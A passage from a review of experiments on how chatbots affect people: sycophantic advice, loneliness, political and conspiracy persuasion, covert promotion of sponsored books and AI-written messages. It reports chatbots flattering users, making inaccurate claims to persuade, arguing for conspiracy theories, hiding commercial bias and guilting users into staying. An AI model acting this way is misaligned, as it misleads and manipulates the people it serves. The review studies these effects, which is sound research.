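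In the live experiment, people also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as objective or honest. This fits the worry that training on users' ratings rewards flattery, since people rated the flattering chatbot higher even though they were less willing to apologise after using it.

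In the second experiment, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Participants thought better of replies they believed were human, but flattery shifted their judgement about as much whichever label they saw, so labelling a reply as AI-written offered little protection. A warm, chatty style made no clear difference to their judgement. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

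The main weakness is that no participants talked to a neutral chatbot. In the live experiment, people rated themselves at about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. The difference could be because flattery raised the ratings, criticism lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

In a later experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) had 1,099 people talk to either a flattering or a neutral chatbot about conflicts. After one conversation, the flattered group didn't blame the other person more than the neutral group did, or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, and someone can refuse to apologise without blaming anyone. But the result makes it more likely that criticism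 produced part of the difference in the earlier experiments.

Experiments on political opinions had a better baseline. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people in total in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned those views or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Flattery made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreement had the opposite effect. Flattered participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

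The third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts, which flattering chatbots usually offer together. Some chatbots gave facts supporting the user's view, and others only offered validation. The one-sided facts contributed most to making attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Much of the effect on opinions could therefore remain even if a company removed the validation. This agrees with the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misled people just by choosing which true facts to report.

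### Three weeks of flattery

All of these conversations were short. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, a model wrote each reply and a second step removed any remaining praise.

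By the end, the flattered group was nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The flattered group also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Yet they spent as much time with others as the neutral group did and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot raising the standard by which people judged their friends. This is plausible and consistent with their statistical analysis, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference is small. The group without a chatbot answered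 only the first and last surveys, so it can't show whether the neutral chatbot changed satisfaction too.

An earlier experiment in the same paper gives the explanation some support. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people rated how they expected a talk about it with someone close to them to go. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. If the woman with the cancelled dinners felt this way, she might never ring a sister who could explain the friend's side.

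Offering people a choice doesn't solve the problem. When 500 participants tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

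### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether chatbots reduce loneliness in a series of experiments published in the Journal of Consumer Research. In one, as Ben Tappin (2026) describes in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, people spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two groups that talked and didn't fall in the other two. In a week-long experiment, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 reported less loneliness on most days than people who were not.

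Tappin also faults the researchers for dropping some participants because of their answers to questions asked after the conversations. If a disappointing chat made people more likely to fail those questions, the remaining chatbot users would look happier than the full group. The results were similar across several experiments, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

There is less evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness over longer periods. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied first-year students, who often know few people when they arrive. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting to a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those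 who texted another student became less lonely. Sam, which the researchers had designed using principles from relationship science, did no better than the journal.

This is consistent with the 15-minute result. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely immediately after a conversation with AI. But texting a fellow student, unlike chatting with Sam, may lead to seeing each other in a lecture or having lunch together.

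Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika, a chatbot sold for companionship, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or relationships. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

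People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had helped their relationships with family and friends more, but they didn't score better on a separate questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire didn't detect, or people who like a chatbot may also rate its effects generously. Random assignment can't settle this, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how humanlike people found Replika.

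### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial alongside OpenAI's analysis of its platform data. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each pairing a mode with a type of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive "engaging" voice. The types of conversation were open-ended, personal, with prompts such as what people were most grateful for, and impersonal, with prompts such as how historical events shaped technology.

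On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

Comparisons between the groups are more informative. People using either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people using text. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt less need for it and less distress without it. People with personal prompts were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent. These differences were small, at 0.03 or 0.04 points for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. The advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

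Even these comparisons are less secure than random assignment suggests, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people used ChatGPT, which itself depended on the group. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. Adjusting for time therefore means comparing different sorts of people. For example, someone who typed for six minutes a day was keener than most of the text group, while someone who spoke to the engaging voice for six minutes was typical of that group.

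In a month-long study, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But heavy use may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may chat for longer and feel lonelier because of the break-up. Adjusting for his starting score can't account for that, because it was taken before she left. Long conversations may also make people lonelier, but researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random to find out.

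### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, took part in a trial that varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the work on socioaffective alignment, was the lead researcher. The trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. The researchers multiplied the vector by five numbers from −1 to +1 to make five versions of the model. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

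The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions, and each person talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A company that compared the two after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much its users would enjoy warmth a month later.

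Attachment grew even as enjoyment declined. People who used warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. They also became more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the split between "wanting" and "liking" in addiction research, where people seek something more while enjoying it less. The comparison may be a little strong, since much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine along with the chatbot.

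They also found that about 23% of individual participants grew sadder at parting from the model while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more showed this pattern. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers and falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

Attachment was strongest at a warmth setting of about +0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 other models on the same scale and placed the typical 2025 release at about +0.28, closer to +0.5 than to the cold end.

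None of this made people measurably better or worse off overall. After a month, users of warm and cold versions had almost identical emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because discussing policy helped slightly. Compared with a separate group who talked to the model only once, people who discussed policy for a month seemed to have improved, while those who discussed personal matters seemed to have stayed the same. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation and month-long studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

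### What people did afterwards

Most of these results are self-reported. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise, but didn't check whether anyone did. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing an apology is closer to making one than choosing a number on a scale, but someone who writes a stubborn letter for a researcher may still apologise to the other person later.

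Kirk and colleagues recorded one behaviour and found weaker effects on it than their questionnaires might suggest. At the end, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time. Overall, 44% did so, but people with warm versions were not clearly more likely to than people with cold ones. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, though the researchers again hadn't assigned people to these two groups at random.

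Wanting to return also doesn't reliably predict whether people will. Four weeks after the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept up their daily task without being paid. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. These participants hadn't sought out a companion, so people who download Replika because they want one may behave differently.

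Design can affect behaviour more directly. The same review describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. In an experiment on a general sample of people, such messages kept them talking for longer, but this does not show whether they came back the next day.

The longest trial lasted four weeks, so none of them measured what happens after six months. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, said that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer people use them, which could make the effects grow. But Kirk and colleagues found that people enjoyed the warm chatbots less over time. In either case, it would be a mistake to estimate the effect of a year's use by multiplying the effect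 of one conversation by the number of conversations.

### What the chatbot replaces

Tappin, who studies persuasion, raises the more basic objection that a chatbot has no single effect on its users, because the effect depends on what they would otherwise have done. Medical researchers face the same issue when a new drug beats a placebo but does worse than the treatment patients already get.

He applies this first to the work of Cheng and colleagues. Their human answers came from columnists and strangers on Reddit, while most people with a grievance probably talk to a husband, a friend or a colleague, who may flatter them as much as a chatbot does, or more. The critical chatbot in the live experiment is also an odd comparison, because hardly anyone who wants to talk about a quarrel looks for an adviser instructed to condemn them. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery had the same effect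 on people's judgement when they thought it came from a person. This strengthens his point, because a flattering friend or relative could presumably do the same damage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman would rate herself 5.2 for being in the right after talking to a flattering chatbot, 5.4 after talking to her sister, 4.8 after brooding alone and 4.4 after talking to a blunt friend. The chatbot lowers her rating by 0.2 if it replaces the sister, but raises it by 0.4 if it replaces brooding and by 0.8 if it replaces the friend. If three in ten chatbot conversations replace the sister, five replace brooding and two replace the friend, her average rating without the chatbot would be 4.9. The chatbot then raises her rating by an average of 0.3, less than a third of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found in their live experiment. Nobody yet has the real ratings or proportions.

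The objection most weakens the claim that chatbots make people less willing to apologise than they would otherwise be. It also weakens the case for using Reddit to measure how much flattery people would get elsewhere. It doesn't affect the finding that flattering and critical versions of the same chatbot have different effects, which Tappin says the study is well designed to measure.

A company deciding how its chatbot should behave needs comparisons between versions. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot is a more useful comparison here than one told to condemn, because a company might release it. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their results on advice and satisfaction, or Kirk and colleagues' results on warmth, as evidence about design. Rathje and colleagues can also say how flattery changed opinions compared with a chat about pets, though not compared with an evening of political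 videos.

The choice of comparison matters more in studies of loneliness, since people usually cite them to argue that chatbots are good or bad for the lonely. Fang and colleagues saw loneliness fall but had no counterfactual. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a quarter of an hour with a chatbot reduces loneliness more than the same time spent on YouTube or sitting alone, which matters if those are what the chatbot replaces. Li and colleagues found that texting a person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. But the researchers had found each student someone to text, and a student who opens a chatbot at midnight may have nobody. For her, the study's journal condition is probably the fairer comparison, and the chatbot made no difference relative to keeping a journal.

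Tappin makes a similar point about Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted for mental health treatment. In a four-week randomised trial, it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. Being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, because it is stressful to know that help exists and not get it. Some patients do wait for months, so the comparison is right for them, but it can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

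Tappin suggests studying what chatbots replace with methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. The answer may change as more people use chatbots, because the friend someone would once have called about a quarrel may be busy talking to a chatbot.

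## Experiments on how far AI systems can change people's minds

In a persuasion experiment, the researchers choose a side and the chatbot argues for it whether or not the participant agrees, unlike a flattering chatbot, which takes the side its user is already on. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot or read a message, and then rate the statement again. A control group does the same but talks about something unrelated. The difference between the two groups is the persuasion effect.

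In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it. After GPT-5.2 argued against the theory, average confidence fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. It also fell by 1.4 points in the control group, which chatted about pets, firefighters or medical care, perhaps because people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time. The effect of the chatbot's arguments was therefore about 13 points.

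On average, participants went from fairly sure to about two-thirds sure. But an average change of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points or that one person in five moved 65. Among participants who started on the believing side of the scale, 23% of those who argued with the chatbot ended on the disbelieving side, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

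*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind. Published in *Science* in December 2025, it describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average persuasion effect across conditions was 9.4 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more than the message did.

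The researchers then varied factors that might make a model more persuasive. One was post-training, the stage of training that includes RLHF. They trained the reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, rather than how much people would like it. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

| Change | Effect without it | Points added |
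|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open-source chatbots | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial chatbots | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for computing is a projection from the models tested, and among commercial models alone, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. Two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. People without much money can also use post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that the reward model raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as the effect of GPT-4o's August 2024 release.

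Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising given how much people worry about targeted propaganda. The models received participants' starting opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions their age, party and other details, but no method added more than a point. The models already adapt to what participants say in conversation, so a profile may add little.

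Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, and found that telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The models' claims were accurate 81% of the time overall, but telling the March 2025 release of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, nearly seven of them (30%) inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

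The false claims don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that makes claims as fast as it can probably gets more of them wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), also points to the volume of claims. The researchers pitted chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the chatbots still moved people 4.6 points further. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a chatbot produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the chatbots write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had since been coached. The debaters might have done better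 with friends than with strangers, or if the researchers had let them paste in prepared text.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied to them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand first reported results from their experiments with conversations about conspiracy theories. Many researchers had assumed that conspiracy beliefs meet a need for identity or belonging, so evidence would hardly change them. The 2024 effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and the experiment with GPT-5.2 produced a similar effect of 0.88.

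*Just the Facts* also tested what caused the effect by removing one feature at a time. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points, but a version told to persuade without facts or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. That version told more stories and talked more about the harm such beliefs do to other people, so appeals to feeling did not make up for the missing evidence. Telling participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the replies. The groups were too small to rule out differences of several points, so these features may still matter a little.

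Conversations with a chatbot also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when few facts are available, though less well. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested them within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both times, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control groups. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied more on urging caution and asking questions.

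Chatbots can also argue for conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. When the chatbot argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

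Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged at 11. Some rise remained because carefully selected true facts can still mislead, as in the model by Chandra and colleagues. Among newer systems, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

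Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all of these conspiracy studies, so the studies are less independent than the same number run by separate teams would be. A different team ran the debating experiments, so those offer some outside support for the role of facts.

### Signing, giving and buying

Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing counted only if participants went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two studies, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

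There was little sign that the conversations that changed opinions more also produced more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions to compare, a moderate link could have gone undetected. But giving facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, produced the smallest rise in signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies produced the largest, at 23.7.

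One of the eight strategies tried to arouse emotion. It raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, but was not unusually effective. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing slightly more, by 21.2 points.

The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support a cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. Those supporters didn't need to change their minds to sign.

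The team that tested debaters also asked 18 professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Because the bonus was so small, the experiment is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could talk someone into a large gift.

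Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could change what people choose for themselves. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, and secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, the share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

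A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, the rate was still 40.7%, and only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias. In all three persuasion conditions, success was most closely linked to making the other books sound worse, by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. Ken Liu's Tilly praises the smoothie shop, but these results suggest that describing coffee unenthusiastically might have sold more smoothies.

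The study included a rough test of reflective endorsement. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and they made this choice again after learning which books were sponsored. At first, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share fell by about 5 percentage points after participants learned about the sponsorship, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction.

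That conclusion seems too strong, because the alternative was a dollar, not another book. A participant might prefer a sponsored thriller to a dollar but still have preferred the novel that the chatbot dismissed in a sentence. She hadn't read either book, so she couldn't tell what she had missed. The experiment also doesn't show that preferences shifted, because the chatbot could change her choice by describing the books unequally, without changing her taste.

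### From public questions to private ones

None of these experiments tried to change how participants felt about their own lives. Most concerned policies, causes or the truth of a theory, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes a little closer to private life because one of its three subjects was anxiety about mathematics. It is a collection of conversations in which each person discussed one subject with the same model over four weeks.

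Persuasion may work differently in private matters. A chatbot can produce 25 checkable claims about immigration, but it knows almost nothing about a woman whose friend keeps cancelling dinner except what she has typed. If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, it has little to persuade her with. But she may also be easier to persuade, because she can't look up whether her friend is selfish and may not have made up her mind.

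In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people's ratings of how far they were in the right differed by about 17% of the scale between flattery and criticism. The difference between the GPT-4o chatbots arguing for and against a conspiracy theory was about 26%. The questions and participants were too different for the gap between these figures to mean much, but AI systems can clearly change people's judgements of their own conduct too.

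Opinions about right and wrong are not emotions. Someone could decide that her friend behaved well and still feel hurt for weeks. To find out whether a chatbot had changed her feelings, researchers would have to ask about them, preferably on several later days and without reminding her of the conversation.

### How long the effects last and how far they reach

Most of the change fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the team that tested debaters contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation study got another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the chatbot nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

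Arguments against one conspiracy theory may sometimes reduce belief in another. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found on his property. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot about the first incident had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. The conversations about Kirk's death had no clear effect on what people believed a few weeks later about an attack on a church in Michigan, but they seemed to lower belief in conspiracies in general by about 3 points.

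Some people conclude from such experiments that AI persuasion is powerful and easy to scale. Chatbots persuade better than professionals, cost little to run and can talk to any number of people. A small open-source model can be nearly as persuasive as a large one. Even a shift of a couple of points that lasts ten months after a single conversation could decide a close vote.

Others point out that it is hard to get people to have that conversation. Participants spent a median of 14 minutes with the chatbots and debaters. If a campaign could persuade 2% of voters to talk for that long, an effect of 12.9 points on those voters would move the average voter by about a quarter of a point, which would shrink to 0.04 points after ten months. Some opinions may also be harder to shift. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in *Nature* in which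 about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

Rival messages can reduce the effect further. After GPT-4o had raised belief in a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another chatbot correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction reached the same people immediately and came with an admission of deception, conditions that political opponents rarely have.

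The sceptics seem to have the better case at present about mass political persuasion, but their argument is much weaker for a chatbot that people already open every evening. Its owner doesn't have to win their attention, and the chatbot could renew an effect the next day that would otherwise fade within weeks. A rival campaign about whether the woman should forgive her friend is also unlikely, although the friend might give her own side if the woman calls her. As with flattery, nobody can infer the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of one.

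### Agreement as a way to earn trust

Persuasion moves people towards a chosen side, whereas flattery strengthens the views they already hold, so averaging people's views can hide the effect of flattery. Suppose one man supports gun control at 70 out of 100 and another at 30, and a flattering chatbot moves them to 80 and 20. The average is still 50, so a persuasion experiment measuring only the average would find no effect, even though the gap between the men has grown from 40 points to 60. Rathje and colleagues could detect this pattern because they measured how extreme people's attitudes became.

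A system could flatter someone by agreeing with her until she trusted it, and then steer her. There is some evidence for each step. In the first conspiracy experiment with GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot that supported the theory as more collaborative than the one that opposed it, and its arguments as stronger. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those who talked to the supportive chatbot, and by 0.37 among those who talked to the opposing one. Separately, Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories were about 2.1 points more effective for each extra point of participants' initial trust in AI.

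Together, these figures suggest that one agreeable conversation makes a chatbot only very slightly more persuasive. The 0.15-point difference in trust would add about 0.3 points of persuasion, and only if trust causes people to be persuaded. A chatbot also didn't need a friendly manner to be convincing, since presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference. Months of agreement might build much more trust in one particular chatbot, but that is a guess. A direct test would randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot for several weeks and then have both chatbots argue for the same unwelcome conclusion.

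Flattery may matter more when the aim is to get someone to act. The petition experiments raised signing mostly among people who already agreed with the cause, and a flattered user already agrees with the chatbot. If a chatbot has spent a week telling the woman that her friend is selfish, it may only have to offer to write an angry message to get her to send one, without changing her mind.

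## Experiments on letting AI write messages and make choices

A chatbot can write the woman's message to her friend without changing her mind, as long as she is willing to send the message or has allowed the chatbot to send it for her. Researchers first tested this kind of help with the short replies that email and messaging apps suggest below a message.

### Suggested replies

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly chose which people could use suggestions from Google's reply system. Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people with access to them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

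When one person used more suggestions, the other found them more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions thought less of them. These results are compatible because people were bad at guessing. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, so some people were judged worse for suggestions they had never used. The benefit of using suggestions is better established than the harm of being suspected, because the researchers randomised access to suggestions but not suspicion. Someone who already disliked their partner may have been quicker to suspect them.

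In a second experiment, 291 pairs of people held conversations with positive suggested replies, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive ones or Google's did. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers left the suggested replies out of the analysis, so the tone changed mainly because people sent the suggestions, not because reading them changed how people wrote.

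### Writing assistants with opinions

Reading an AI's suggestions seems to affect people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

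Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Their topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that participants' views moved towards the assistant's even if they used none of its text. Most participants didn't notice the bias or the change in their views, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

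*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, though the study wasn't designed to test cause and effect. The writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they saw. If the explanation is right, the woman could agree with every sentence of a draft about her hurt feelings and never think about her friend's sick father. Similarly, the user in Chandra and colleagues' model heard only true facts and was still misled.

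### How recipients value the message

People tend to like comforting messages written by AI. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers' average empathy ratings were 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology and between 4.14 and 4.20 for replies by three language models.

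In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote the replies, and the researchers varied who readers thought had written them. Readers rated the same message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed it came from a person, according to Hebrew University's summary (2025). In an experiment described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, readers found "human" replies less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited them.

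People's dislike of the AI label can cancel out the benefit of AI's better writing. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people who knew who had really replied felt equally heard by AI and by humans. By contrast, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that people preferred AI's relationship advice however it was labelled. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

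Most of these readers were judging comfort from a stranger or a machine, but the friend who gets the woman's apology is judging the woman herself. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a message's sender, with 399 participants. In the first study, participants imagined a neighbourhood event that went badly, which a friend called John had either helped with or run with their help. They then read a message in which John apologised or blamed them. ChatGPT had written all the messages, but only some were labelled as written with AI help.

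Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings:

evidence of warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message provides no evidence about John's warmth. Suppose someone rates an unlabelled apology 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, for a score of 0.8. If the label changes the ratings to 7 and 4, the score falls to 0.64, so the apology still counts in John's favour, but less.

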